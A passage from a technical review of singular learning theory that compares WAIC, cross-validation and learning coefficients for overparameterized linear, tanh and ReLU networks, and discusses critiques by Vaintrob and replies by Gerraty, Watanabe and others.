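for an example with leverage h. This never exceeds 0.046 nats, so for this kind of test loss WAIC is nearly right at every ratio of parameters to examples.

New inputs are another matter. When the model predicts an example it has not seen, the uncertainty in the fitted value is not h but h/(1 − h), where h is the leverage that the example would have had in training. The average test loss is then

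S − ½ log(1 − h)

which grows without limit as h approaches 1. WAIC never rises above S + 0.35. The table compares the correction with the true gaps, in nats per example, for large n and d. The inputs are independent Gaussians with variance 1/d and the true weights come from the prior.

| Examples per parameter | Prior variance | V_n/n | Gap, same inputs | Gap, new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.086 | 0.083 | 0.087 |
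| 1 | 1 | 0.309 | 0.276 | 0.355 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.369 | 0.328 | 0.463 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.495 | 0.475 | 1.329 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.500 | 0.498 | 2.459 |

With ten examples per parameter, the correction is within 1% of the gap for new inputs. At d = n and a prior variance of 1, it is 13% too small, which may be tolerable. With the widest prior, it is too small by a factor of five.

The asymptotic relations do much worse than WAIC. In the previous section's example of a million independent inputs of variance 1 and a thousand examples, λ = ν = 500,000. The relations therefore predict a test loss 500 nats above the entropy and a training loss 500 nats below it. The actual figures are about 6.9 above and 0.15 below. WAIC, which uses the measured V_n instead of its limit, estimates the test loss at 0.35 nats above the entropy, which is far too low but possible.

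The failure comes from the higher-order terms in the expansion. For an example with leverage h, the exact cross-validation loss contains −½ log(1 − h), whose power series in h diverges at h = 1. WAIC matches this series up to the h² term and then falls short by about h³. Its accuracy therefore depends on the leverage, and the ratio of parameters to examples matters only through its effect on leverage. The average leverage is N_eff/n, where N_eff is MacKay's effective number of parameters, computed from the training data. In the previous section's power-law model, with a million parameters and a million examples, the population formula gave an N_eff of about 1,569. If the inputs are well behaved and no example has unusual influence, the average leverage is about 0.0016, and WAIC should be almost exact even though d = n.

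Cross-validation has no such limit in principle, since the identity behind it holds for every n and d. Watanabe draws the same contrast in the 2024 review, noting that information criteria need a sufficiently large n. In practice, training the model n times takes a lot of computation, so the usual shortcut is to reweight samples from a single posterior by 1/p(X_i|w). In this regression model those weights have infinite variance once h_i reaches one half, as it does in the last two rows of the table. Watanabe warns in the 2022 review that the shortcut becomes unstable when a sample contains high-leverage points. He also notes that with fixed inputs WAIC estimates the loss for new labels at those inputs, while cross-validation does not, which fits the calculation above.

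### Functional variance in overparameterized models

The main theoretical result for d > n comes from Okuno and Yano (2021), in *A generalization gap estimation for overparameterized models via the Langevin functional variance*. They study linear regression with at least as many parameters as examples, and compare V_n with what they call the Gibbs gap, which is the gap between test and training loss for a single parameter vector drawn from the posterior, summed over the examples. The test and training sets share the same inputs, and the Gibbs gap equals Σh_i. They prove that the average of V_n over the noise approaches the Gibbs gap at a rate of roughly 1/√n, regardless of the number of parameters.

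The result assumes that the variance of the inputs, summed over all coordinates, stays bounded as the model grows, and that no true coefficient is larger than a constant over √d. It also assumes that the prior variance shrinks like 1/n, which amounts to a fixed ridge penalty α on the average squared error. Under these conditions Σh_i is at most the average squared length of an input divided by α, so it stays bounded and the average leverage falls like 1/n. The theorem therefore covers models with more parameters than examples, but only if the data determine a bounded number of directions, and it does not cover models that fit every label exactly.

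Their exact formula for the bias shows that when every leverage is 1, V_n is n/2 and the Gibbs gap is n, so V_n is only half the gap. In Watanabe's limit, the Gibbs gap and the gap for the predictive distribution are both 2ν/n per example. At full leverage they differ by a factor of two, even for the same inputs, so no single value of ν could describe both.

Okuno and Yano checked the theorem with 1.5 parameters per example and three spectra:

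- With ten equally important directions and 400 examples, the Gibbs gap was 9.09 and the expected V_n was 8.95.
- With singular values of the input matrix proportional to 1/i and 800 examples, the two numbers were 4.46 and 4.43.
- With singular values proportional to 1/√i, which violate the bounded-variance condition, V_n was 17 per cent too small at 200 examples and 7 per cent too small at 800.

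A version of the older Takeuchi criterion, adapted to singular Hessians, gave 788 in the second case because it roughly counts the nonzero eigenvalues, however small.

In neural networks, the gap between training and test loss can be estimated by using Langevin dynamics in place of exact posterior sampling. The method starts at the trained weights, keeps taking gradient steps with added Gaussian noise, and records how much each example's log-likelihood varies. It was tested on networks with one hidden layer of tanh units and between 350 and 2,550 parameters. With 50 examples, the estimate was between 31 and 65 per cent of the true gap. With 1,000 examples, it was between 80 and 106 per cent in the networks that still had more parameters than examples. For the largest network, the estimate was 7.3 against a true gap of 15.9 with 50 examples, and 32.8 against 31.9 with 1,000.

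High leverage would explain the shortfall at 50 examples. If the linear formula carries over, a gap of 15.9 over 50 examples corresponds to an average leverage of about 0.3. But the sampler ran for only 3,000 small steps from the trained weights, and V_n is also too small when the chain has not spread over the whole posterior, so the experiment does not separate the two causes. The true gap in these runs is also the gap for fresh labels at the training inputs, the case in which the linear calculation is most favourable to V_n. Judging by the linear model, the estimate could be much further off for new inputs in a network that fits its training labels exactly.

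## Wide networks learning the zero function

In the quadratic models above, one can calculate λ(n) at every sample size from a list of curvatures. Few neural networks allow anything similar, but a two-layer network that learns from pure noise comes close. It has M inputs, H hidden tanh units and N outputs, and it computes

f(x) = Σ a_h tanh(b_h · x)

The sum runs over the hidden units. The vector b_h holds the M input weights of unit h, and a_h holds its N output weights. The training labels are Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance 1, so the best function is zero and every hidden unit is redundant. The network outputs zero if all output weights are zero, all input weights are zero, or the units cancel each other. K(w) is half the average squared length of the output.

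### Training one layer or both

In the 2026 paper on wide networks, Watanabe compares two Bayesian learners on this task. One draws the input weights b at random, keeps them fixed and learns only the output weights a. This is linear regression on H random features, and it resembles the infinitely wide networks of kernel theories, whose hidden features hardly change during training. The other trains both layers. Inputs are uniform on the cube from −1 to 1, and all weights have standard normal priors.

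At every sample size, the full learner's expected free energy is at most that of the fixed-layer learner averaged over random choices of b. For a given b, let p(D|b) be the probability of the training labels averaged over a. The fixed-layer learner has free energy −log p(D|b), while the full learner averages p(D|b) over b before taking the logarithm. The bound follows from Jensen's inequality, because minus the log of an average is at most the average of minus the log. It holds without assumptions about the network or the true distribution. However, some choices of b can give the fixed-layer learner a lower free energy than the full learner.

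Expected free energy is a sum of test errors, so the full learner's total test error over the first n examples is never larger either. Its test error at a particular n could still be larger. Watanabe rules this out only if the difference between the two free energies never shrinks as n grows.

The second theorem in the paper concerns the limit. For M and N much smaller than H, and H much smaller than n, the average test errors are

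fixed layer: HN/(2n) + o(1/n)

both layers: at most α(M) H^(M/(M+1)) N^(1/(M+1)) / n + o(1/n)

with α(M) = (M/2) · (2/(M−1)!)^(1/(M+1)), which stays between 0.7 and 1.7. The fixed-layer model is regular, so its λ is half the number of trained weights. The full model is singular. For 100 inputs, 100 outputs and 10,000 hidden units, the paper gives 500,000 for the fixed layer and at most 13,737 for both layers, although the full learner trains two million weights instead of one million.

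The bound is uninformative for a network with many inputs and a single output. With M = 100, N = 1 and H = 10,000, it gives about 13,100, while the coefficient with the fixed layer is 5,000. Setting a to zero already shows that the full model's λ cannot exceed HN/2, which is also 5,000 here.

Neither formula says how much larger than H the sample size must be. For the fixed-layer learner, the proof shows what the o(1/n) term contains. The test error is approximately

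(N/2) Σ ν_h/(1 + nν_h)

averaged over b, where the ν_h are the H eigenvalues of the matrix of average products of hidden units. As in the quadratic model, n has to pass every threshold 1/ν_h before this becomes HN/(2n), and the smallest eigenvalues can be extremely small.

### Where the small coefficient comes from

The case of one input and one output shows why λ can be so low. Expanding tanh in powers of x gives

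f(x) = x Σ a_h b_h − (x³/3) Σ a_h b_h³ + (2x⁵/15) Σ a_h b_h⁵ − …

The output is small if each of these sums is small. Suppose that every input weight is at most n^(−t) in size. The prior probability of this is about n^(−Ht), so it costs Ht log n nats. The sum with power p is then at most about n^(−pt), and it has to be about n^(−1/2) or less for n examples not to notice it. Forcing it down the rest of the way costs another (½ − pt) log n, or nothing if pt already exceeds ½. Hence

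λ ≤ Ht + Σ max(0, ½ − pt)

with the sum over odd p. For H = 128 the best choice is t = 1/46, which gives 2.78 + 2.87 = 5.65.

This bound is exact. Aoyagi and Watanabe found the value for M = N = 1 in 2005, and Watanabe quotes it as

λ = (H + r² + r)/(4r + 2)

where r is √H rounded down to a whole number. At H = 128, r is 11 and λ = 260/46 ≈ 5.65. A regular model with 256 weights would have 128, and the fixed-layer model has 64. For large H the formula is close to √H/2, so multiplying the width by four only doubles λ.

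The optimal t implies that the limit is remote, because input weights in the region that determines λ shrink only as n^(−1/46). At a million examples their size is about 0.74, which is ordinary for a standard normal weight. It would fall to 0.1 only at 10⁴⁶ examples.

### More inputs, more outputs and other activations

The same calculation works for any M and N, except that there are several monomials of each degree and each output needs its own set. Watanabe (2001) proved in *Learning efficiency of redundant neural networks in Bayesian estimation* that such networks have a lower free energy than regular models when n is large. The 2026 bound extends that work.

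*Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) reduces the calculation to a counting rule. The rule counts monomials from the lowest degree up, each of them N times, until their degrees sum to HM, the number of input weights, or the count reaches HN. If the last monomial would take the sum past HM, only a fraction of it is counted. Half the final count is an upper bound on λ. With H = 128 and one input and output, the degrees are 1, 3, 5 and so on, with one monomial each. The first eleven degrees sum to 121, which leaves 7 of the 23 needed for the next monomial, so λ ≤ 11.30/2 = 5.65 again.

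For the example with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and 10,000 hidden units, the rule gives a bound of 170,000, not 13,737. The buyer has a budget of a million, takes all 10,000 items of price 1, and spends the remaining 990,000 on 330,000 items of price 3. The finite-width bound in Watanabe's paper is also 170,000, at t = 1/6. The figure of 13,737 comes from a simplification that holds when H goes to infinity with M fixed. There are 171,700 monomials of degree 3 in 100 variables, so 10,000 hidden units are far too few for that limit. Based on these bounds, training both layers still reduces the coefficient by a factor of about three, rather than 36.

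The number of inputs matters a great deal. For 128 tanh units and one output, the rule gives these bounds:

| Inputs | Upper bound on λ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.65 |
| 2 | 18 |
| 3 | 34.6 |
| 4 | 52 |
| 5 or more | 64 |

From five inputs on, there are enough input weights to meet every requirement, and the bound is no better than for a fixed first layer. Adding outputs makes the number of input weights limiting again, because it adds requirements without adding input weights. With several inputs, the rule can overstate λ. In Kurumadani's example of a linear network with d inputs, d hidden units and d outputs, the rule gives d²/2, but the exact value is close to 3d²/8.

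λ depends on which powers appear in the activation function's Taylor series. The series for e^x − 1 contains every power, so it has many low-order terms, and λ rises to 7.75 for 128 units with one input and one output. The series for swish contains powers 1, 2, 4, 6 and so on, and the bound is 5.89. Watanabe's bound requires an odd activation whose series contains every odd power, while the fixed-layer result requires only linearly independent hidden units.

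If the data come from a tanh network with H* hidden units, each true unit adds (M + N)/2 to Kurumadani's bound, and the surplus units follow the same rule as when the true function is zero. With one input, one output and five true units in a network of 128, the bound is 10.5. Surplus units can also copy a true unit instead of having weights near zero, but for tanh with one output, copying gives a smaller bound only if there are nine or fewer surplus units.

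### A finite-sample calculation

For one input and one output it is possible to bound the actual penalty at realistic n. Given b, the loss is quadratic in a, so the formula ½ Σ log(1 + ns_i) from the quadratic model applies, with the eigenvalues ν_h as curvatures. Averaging over b and using Jensen's inequality twice gives

E[F_n] − nS ≤ ½ Σ log(1 + nHτ_j)

where the τ_j are the eigenvalues of the kernel tanh(bx) tanh(bx′) averaged over b. The bound holds for the full learner and, averaged over b, for the fixed-layer learner.

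Take H = 128 and let both x and the input weights be uniform between −1 and 1. The change of prior leaves λ as it was, since the density is still positive at b = 0. A numerical calculation gives 0.0903, 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ and 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ for the first three τ_j, and each later one is smaller than the last by a factor of about 2,200. The table compares the resulting bound with the leading term of the free energy formula, in nats. (There is no log log n term here, because the multiplicity is 1 unless H is a perfect square.)

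| n | Upper bound on the penalty | 5.65 log n (both layers) | 64 log n (fixed layer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 5.5 | 39 | 442 |
| 10⁶ | 12.8 | 78 | 884 |
| 10¹² | 37 | 156 | 1,768 |

At a million examples, nearly 4,000 per weight, the leading term is at least six times too large for the full learner and at least 69 times too large for the fixed-layer learner. Both penalties lie between 0 and 13 nats, so they differ by at most 13 nats even though the coefficients are 5.65 and 64. The fixed-layer learner's effective coefficient is at most 1.3 here and would reach 60 only with more than 10³⁹⁰ examples.

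By a rough argument, the full learner's coefficient levels off once the data constrain about √H of the sums Σ a_h b_h^p. Suppose the data constrain J of them. Shrinking every input weight by a factor s lowers the log prior probability by H log(1/s) nats. It also loosens the constraint on the sum with power p by a factor s^p, which adds back p log(1/s) nats. The powers 1, 3, …, 2J − 1 add up to J², so the gain exceeds the loss only when J exceeds √H. Until then, the input weights keep their ordinary sizes, the singularity at b = 0 has little influence, and λ(n) is about J/2. After that, the weights shrink as n grows, J stays near √H, and λ(n) stays near √H/2.

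The network with H = 128 has only 256 weights and an exactly singular loss, but the change comes when the data constrain about 11.3 sums. With uniform inputs and weights, each further sum requires about 2,200 times as much data, so reaching the change takes roughly 10³⁵ examples.

According to Watanabe, the posterior can switch abruptly between regions, as in the first section's example, only if the first layer also learns, because the space of functions doesn't change when the first layer is fixed. For the zero function, the rough argument suggests that the posterior changes gradually instead.

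### Vaintrob's count of visible modes

Dmitry Vaintrob's *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* (2026) uses the same task to criticize the theory directly. An earlier post, *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, had argued that the formula might need a number of examples exponential in the number of parameters. The later post tries to show this in a case where the theory is correct in the limit and the loss is exactly singular. The network has one input, one output, 128 tanh units and no biases, and the inputs are standard normal.

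The argument relies on expanding the network's output in Hermite polynomials, which are orthogonal under the normal distribution. Twice the loss gap is then the sum of the squared coefficients, and each coefficient is a "mode" that the data may or may not constrain. The coefficients decay quickly because tanh, as a function of a complex variable, is analytic except at isolated points, the nearest of which lie π/2 from the real line. For weights up to 1 in size, the kth squared coefficient therefore falls at least about as fast as exp(−π√k). Vaintrob computed the coefficients of random networks numerically and found decay of this form.

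With n examples, mode k has almost no effect on the posterior while n is well below exp(π√k). So the data constrain only modes up to about k = (log n/π)². For example, the hundredth mode becomes visible at about 4 × 10¹³ examples. A constrained mode adds at most about ½ to λ(n), as a quadratic direction does, and tanh is an odd function, so only odd k count. This gives the estimate

λ(n) ≲ ¼ (log n/π)²

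Vaintrob thinks a bound of this type would be easy to make rigorous, and conjectures that λ(n) actually grows like (log n)² until it reaches its limit. The penalty would then grow like (log n)³ instead of log n. If the estimate were exact, λ(n) would be 4.8 at a million examples and the penalty would be 22 nats.

A sampling experiment in the post tested the conjecture by measuring the coefficient at a range of inverse temperatures. Inverse temperature plays the role of n here because the loss was computed for infinite data. The square root of the measured coefficient grew linearly with the logarithm of the inverse temperature, as the conjecture predicts. According to the post, sampling at low temperatures is delicate and the measurement could be flawed. An experiment over a limited range of temperatures also cannot easily distinguish the square of the logarithm from a nearby power.

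In this example, every second derivative of K is zero at a = b = 0, so counting nonzero Hessian eigenvalues would suggest that the data constrain nothing at any n. The thresholds come from the sizes of the higher-order terms.

### The correction

The post took the limiting coefficient, λ, to be 64. If all output weights are zero, the 128 input weights can take any value, so λ is at most 128/2. Vaintrob also considered the point where both layers are zero, but judged that the extra flatness there did not lower λ. Benjamin Gerraty, a doctoral student at the University of Melbourne who works on singular learning theory, objected in the comments that the true λ is much smaller. The exact formula gives 260/46, or about 5.65.

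The error changes the post's main conclusion considerably. Here is a calculation with the estimate above, setting ¼ (log n/π)² equal to each value of λ:

| Assumed limit | Sample size at which the estimate reaches it |
|---|---|
| 64 | 7 × 10²¹ |
| 5.65 | 3 × 10⁶ |

Three million examples is a lot for 256 weights, but datasets of that size are ordinary. The estimate is rough. It ignores the factor of H by which many units can strengthen a mode, and including it would make the crossing earlier. It also assumes the network can vary each mode freely, but most units have input weights well below 1 and contribute little to the higher modes, which would make the crossing later. The mode count alone no longer shows that the limit is out of reach for this network. With uniform inputs, the crossing is at roughly 10³⁵ examples even with the correct coefficient, because bounded inputs give far less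 information about the high powers of x than occasional large inputs do.

Vaintrob accepted the correction, which Watanabe had also made by email, but answered that the basic problem remained because the free energy stays under the mode-count bound up to a very large sample size. This is right for wide enough networks. If λ is √H/2, the estimate reaches the bound at exp(4.44 H^(1/4)) examples, which grows faster than any power of the width. For 10,000 hidden units, that is 2 × 10¹⁹ examples. With the post's original value of H/2, it would have been exp(4.44 √H), or about 10¹⁹³. In both cases, the required sample size grows more slowly than exponentially in the number of parameters, contrary to the post's description.

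### Networks that reach their limit early

Gerraty accepted the reply for tanh but disputed the post's claim that the conclusion holds for any analytic activation. The identity function is analytic, and it makes the network linear. *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (Aoyagi, 2025) gives exact coefficients for linear networks of any depth. For a two-layer linear network without biases that learns the zero function, with M inputs, N outputs and H hidden units, λ = MN/2 whenever H is at least M + N. With 100 inputs and 100 outputs, λ is 5,000 whether the network has 200 hidden units or a million. Adding a softmax, which turns the outputs into probabilities, removes one effective output and lowers λ to 4,950.

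The limit also arrives early. With one input and one output, the linear network computes ux, where u = Σ a_h b_h. For a wide network with standard normal weights, u is approximately normal with variance H, so for inputs of variance 1

λ(n) ≈ ½ · nH/(1 + nH)

At H = 128 this is already 0.496 with a single example, and more width brings it closer to ½. The number of weights is irrelevant here to how much data is needed for the formula to hold.

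The post had exempted highly symmetric tasks on linear models and shallow quadratic ones, along with very small models of perhaps 20 parameters. So the linear network contradicts the post's general statement about activations more than its argument about tanh. Vaintrob agreed that linear networks have a much lower coefficient and added that an activation with a sparse Taylor series would too. Kurumadani's rule confirms this, since 128 units with one input and output would have a coefficient of at most 3.4 if the only powers in the series were 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on.

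ReLU networks are less straightforward. Aoyagi's theorem for two-layer ReLU networks divides the inputs into regions where the network is linear and adds up the coefficients of the corresponding groups of units. Gerraty notes that the total can be independent of width, and expects that the required sample size would then be too.

A small example shows that the second statement does not always follow from the first. The network has one input that can be positive or negative, one output, 128 ReLU units, no biases and a standard normal prior on its weights. Units with positive input weights respond only to positive x and the others only to negative x, so the network's output has one slope on each side of zero. Both slopes must be zero for the network to compute the zero function, and each contributes ½, so the coefficient is 1 for almost every draw from the prior. But if all 128 input weights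 have the same sign, one slope is automatically zero and the coefficient is ½, so the theorem's λ is ½ at any width. Such draws have prior probability 2^(−127), which adds 88 nats to their free energy, and they dominate the posterior only from about 10⁷⁵ examples on. The effective coefficient gets close to 1 almost immediately and stays there at any realistic sample size, where the formula works well with 1 in place of λ.

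Both λ and the number of visible modes increase with the number of input variables. There are roughly D^M/M! monomials of degree up to D in M variables when D is large, so a sample that constrains a dozen patterns in one dimension may constrain thousands in ten. Vaintrob expects higher-dimensional or irregular data to produce less orderly spectra, and notes that non-smooth activations such as ReLU have spectra that decay less steeply. The (log n)² law and the crossing points above do not apply to such networks, and one would have to compute the spectrum for the specific data.

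## Losses that are only nearly singular

A network that learns the zero function has an exactly singular loss, but real data seldom come from a function that simple. A slight change to the target can remove the singularity, as the term τ(a² + b²) did for K = a²b² in the first section. When it does, the formula has a different λ, however slight the change, and it is unclear which λ applies to a network trained on real data.

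### Degeneracies that survive a change in the data

Take a linear network with 100 inputs, ten hidden units and 100 outputs. It computes UVx, where V is the 10 × 100 matrix of input weights and U is the 100 × 10 matrix of output weights. Let the labels be Mx plus noise of variance 1, with independent inputs of mean zero and variance 1. Then

K = ½‖UV − M‖²

where ‖·‖² means the sum of the squared entries.

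The architecture makes 100 of the 2,000 directions in weight space flat, whatever M is. For any invertible 10 × 10 matrix G, replacing U with UG and V with G⁻¹V leaves the product UV, and therefore the loss, unchanged, and G has 100 entries. If M has rank 10, there are no other flat directions, and λ = 1,900/2 = 950.

If M is zero, there are many more. For example, five hidden units can have zero output weights and the other five zero input weights, while the remaining 1,000 weights are arbitrary. Small changes to the 1,000 zero weights move UV in only 975 independent directions, because 25 combinations of these changes cancel. This gives λ = 975/2 = 487.5, which matches the exact formula in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*.

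Now let M have ten singular values, all equal to s. Singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches a set of perpendicular directions, and the rank is the number of nonzero ones. They are unrelated to singular models. λ is 950 when s > 0 and 487.5 when s = 0. A matrix drawn at random from those the network can represent has rank 10 with probability one, so only the value 950 is stable under small changes in the data.

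In *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Filan interviews Murfet, a mathematician who applies the theory to deep learning. Murfet calls the symmetries that come with the architecture boring and finds the theory interesting because different solutions have different kinds of degeneracy. The objection about stability therefore concerns the part of the theory that its proponents care about most.

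### When small singular values become visible

The jump from 487.5 to 950 happens only in the limit of infinite n. To see what happens before that, write U = √s U′ and V = √s V′. Then

nK = ns² · ½‖U′V′ − M/s‖²

and M/s has ten singular values of 1, whatever s is. When s is small, the data can therefore distinguish M from the zero matrix only through the product ns².

If ns² is small, the penalty A(n) for M is close to the penalty for a zero matrix. With independent standard normal priors on the weights, it is never lower, and by Jensen's inequality it is at most 5ns² nats higher. For s = 0.01 and 10,000 examples, the difference is at most 5 nats out of several thousand, and λ(n) is still close to 487.5. If ns² is large, the coefficient is 950. Because the difference between the two penalties can depend only on ns², it then grows like 462.5 log(ns²).

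For a zero matrix, the posterior average of ‖UV‖² is 2λ/n = 975/n (again leaving out the sampling noise), so each of the ten singular values is about 10/√n. The change therefore occurs at roughly n = 100/s², where a true singular value s begins to stand out. For s = 0.01, that is a million examples. The factor of 100 comes from the number of inputs and outputs.

λ(n) can also plateau in between. If five singular values are 1 and the other five are 0.001, λ(n) stays near 722, the coefficient for a matrix of rank 5, from roughly ten thousand examples to several million. It approaches 950 only well beyond a hundred million. On the plateau, the formula works well with the rank-5 coefficient, even though the true matrix has rank 10.

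Watanabe and Amari, in *The Effect of Singularities in a Learning Machine*, calculated a crossover of this kind with the sampling noise included. Their model is

y = a Σ b_j e_j(x) + noise

where a is a single number, b has N components and the e_j are fixed orthonormal functions. The true vector of coefficients has length t/√n, so it shrinks as the sample grows and always stays at the edge of visibility. In the limit, n times the test error is ½ at t = 0, where the singularity is exact. It tends to N/2, the value for a regular model with N parameters, as t increases. For large t it is approximately

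N/2 − (N−1)(N−3)/(2t²)

With N = 6 and a true vector of fixed length 0.01, t reaches 10 at a million examples. The expression then gives 2.93, compared with a limit of 3.

A near-singularity does not always help. For N = 2, the learner does worse than the regular model once t passes 2.8, and for N = 3 it does worse when t is between 3.8 and 6.8. For N ≥ 4 it always does better. Watanabe and Amari also note that the model with the lower free energy can have the higher test error. For any fixed t, a model that always outputs zero has the lower free energy once n is large enough, because the ½ log n penalty outgrows a bounded improvement in fit. For large t, however, the zero model has the higher test error.

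### Vaintrob's critique

Vaintrob's 2025 post *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* bases a general critique on this instability. Vaintrob accepts that Watanabe's theorem holds for a fixed network as n goes to infinity, but argues that almost any error in the assumed loss destroys the loss's nontrivial singularities. Such errors can come from the data or from the architecture, since sigmoid units, for example, can only approximate a polynomial. According to the post, the true limit would then be that of a nonsingular loss, apart from small corrections for symmetry.

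This is correct for arbitrary changes to a function. The matrix model behaves the same way, except that the corrections for symmetry can be large. With 100 hidden units instead of ten, the network has 20,000 weights, and the symmetries alone reduce λ from 10,000 to 5,000.

Vaintrob concedes that these general arguments are not strong by themselves, since a worst case may not occur in practice, and so gives two examples. The first approximates a weight matrix from a trained network by a product of two smaller matrices, as in LoRA, a method for fine-tuning networks cheaply. Most singular values of such matrices reportedly fall off like i^(−α), with α between 0.3 and 0.5. Vaintrob asserts that treating the values below some cutoff as zero and using the λ for the resulting rank fails to give even the leading behaviour of the free energy at any n, but omits the derivation and admits to "blackboxing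 a lot of math".

The scaling argument supports part of this claim. For a 100 × 100 matrix with s_i = i^(−0.4) and a network with 100 hidden units, the rough rule above implies that the largest singular value becomes visible at about 100 examples, the tenth at 630, the eleventh at 680 and the last at 4,000. The step from the tenth to the eleventh is an 8 per cent increase in n, but a singular value needs a far larger increase to go from invisible to fully resolved, so these changes overlap. λ(n) therefore rises gradually to 5,000 without settling at the coefficient for any lower rank. Setting all the singular values after the tenth to zero would remove 56 per cent of the total sum of squares, which is not a small change to the truth.

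However, the post also warns that guaranteeing the theory's prediction could take, in the worst case, a number of examples exponential in some power of the number of parameters. The matrix example needs far fewer. Its last threshold is at 4,000 examples, and it has 20,000 weights. For an N × N matrix with N hidden units, the last threshold is about N^(1+2α), which is at most N² when α is no more than ½, while the network has 2N² weights. Getting N output values from each example lowers the threshold, but it would still be polynomial in N with one output value per example. The number of examples needed is exponential only if some effects are exponentially small, like those of the high modes in the tanh network that learns zero.

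The second example is modular addition, which is addition with wrap-around, as on a clock. *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) develops a theory of feature learning for this task and relates grokking, a sudden late rise in test accuracy, to first-order phase transitions in physics.

Vaintrob describes a mean-field analysis of the same task, in which each hidden unit behaves to first order like an independent draw from a fixed distribution. The free energy is then roughly proportional to the number of units, with a coefficient given by an integral over that distribution. This coefficient need not be rational, whereas Watanabe's λ always is. In an idealised setting, this description holds as long as n is below some exponential function of the number of units.

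An irrational coefficient is consistent with Watanabe's theorem, because λ(n) can take any value before it reaches its limit. But it suggests that the geometry around a best parameter is a poor guide to the free energy at those sample sizes. Vaintrob reports that experiments agree with the mean-field prediction but does not calculate the network's limiting λ, so the example doesn't show how far λ(n) is from its limit.

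The post's broadest conclusion is that realistic networks have no singular approximation with much predictive power. Vaintrob bases this partly on a belief that measured coefficients do not level off as the theory predicts, but the post presents no measurements to support that belief.

### Regions that compete at finite n

Singular learning theory has a reply that does not require the best parameter to be singular. It relies on the competition between regions described in the first section. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, apply the free energy formula to each region separately, which gives region α a free energy of about

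nL_n(w_α) + λ_α log n + c_α

where w_α is the best parameter in the region. The term c_α combines the prior probability of the region, the log log n term and the remainder. Even if the truth is not exactly simple, a simple region can hold most of the posterior over a long range of n, and its λ_α then governs the complexity penalty.

This largely answers the complaint that λ changes abruptly when the truth changes slightly. But the sample size at which one region replaces another depends on c_α, which is often omitted in such comparisons. In the matrix model with ten hidden units and s = 0.01, treating M as zero costs 5s² = 0.0005 nats per example and reduces the coefficient by 462.5. Without the constants, the two descriptions are equally good when

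0.0005n = 462.5 log n

which gives about 15 million examples. By the earlier estimate, the change occurs near one million. The main reason is that the extra penalty for the rank-10 solutions is 462.5 log(ns²) rather than 462.5 log n, which makes it smaller by 4,260 nats. Allowing for this brings the estimate down to 5.9 million, and most of the remaining discrepancy comes from a constant that depends on the size of the matrix.

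Nearly flat directions make the constant terms in the free energy large and negative, as in the quadratic model. Leaving them out makes the simpler region appear to keep the lower free energy up to much larger sample sizes than it does.

The derivation assumes that each region has its minimum in its interior, and the matrix model also violates this assumption. When s is above zero, the point U = V = 0 is a saddle, so the loss decreases in some directions away from it. The posterior therefore moves gradually from nearly zero matrices to matrices of rank 10 and need not jump between separate basins.

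Proponents of the theory acknowledge the difficulty. *DSLT 2. Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor* says that turning asymptotic formulas into statements about finite n requires care, because the constant term absorbs many other effects. Murfet told Filan that unknown lower-order terms could prevent the predicted transitions even in toy systems, and that scepticism was reasonable until experiments found such transitions.

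### The toy model of superposition

One of those experiments, from 2023, used a small network that compresses six features into two numbers and is trained to reconstruct the features from them. The network has 18 parameters, and its output for an input x is ReLU(WᵀWx + b). Only one feature is active in each example. The six columns of W are points in the plane, and in the solutions that matter most they form regular polygons.

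In the pentagon solution, the network ignores one feature. A negative bias keeps the corresponding output at zero, so that bias and the two entries of a short sixth column can vary without changing the loss. This flatness is exact however often each feature occurs, so it does not depend on a special truth. In the hexagon solution those three parameters matter, which adds 3/2 to the coefficient:

| Solution | Local learning coefficient | Loss |
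|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 7 | 0.06874 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 0.04819 |

Chen and colleagues predicted that the posterior would switch from pentagons to hexagons at about 600 examples. They sampled the posterior for ten datasets at each sample size and found the switch between 600 and 700. The prediction agrees well with this result, at sample sizes that give more than 30 examples per parameter. They advise against reading much into the comparison below 400 examples, where the samples are harder to classify and it is less clear that the formula should apply.

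The constants matter even here. With the losses in the table, the two leading terms balance at about 445 examples. The likelihood in the paper contains a factor of ½ that the tabulated loss omits, and including it moves the balance to about 1,010. A difference of about three nats between the constants would shift either result to 600. The experiment is therefore better evidence for competing regions than for omitting c_α. A difference of three nats may be typical of a model with 18 parameters, but the discrepancy in the matrix model, which has 2,000 parameters, was thousands of nats.

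These predictions concern the posterior, and gradient descent may behave differently. In the same toy model, training tended to move from solutions with high loss and low estimated coefficients to solutions with low loss and high estimated coefficients. But Chen and colleagues never saw training go from a pentagon to a hexagon, and they stress that a transition in the posterior need not have a counterpart in training. According to Levine, whether the geometry predicts which solutions gradient descent selects is a central open problem. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) also points out that the theory describes a growing sample, while grokking happens during training on a fixed dataset.

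### Removing the weak patterns from the truth

Comparing regions works best when each region has its own minimum. A trained language model is probably not at a minimum of the population loss, so it is surprising that estimates of its local learning coefficient are sensible at all. Chen and Murfet propose an explanation that keeps the same regions but changes the true distribution.

The probabilities of each continuation y after each context x form a matrix, which a weighted singular value decomposition splits into patterns called modes. In the simplest case, y always follows x and never follows anything else. This pair forms a mode with singular value √q(x), where q(x) is the probability of x, so rare patterns have small singular values. In a large text corpus, one strong mode is a comma following words such as "Additionally" and "Similarly", and another is "to" following "in order" and "in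 response".

Chen and Murfet then keep the modes above a cutoff and replace the true distribution with the closest distribution built from those modes. A network that has learned the strong patterns and none of the weak ones could be at a minimum for this truncated distribution. At the plateau at 722, for example, the data behave as if the five small singular values were zero.

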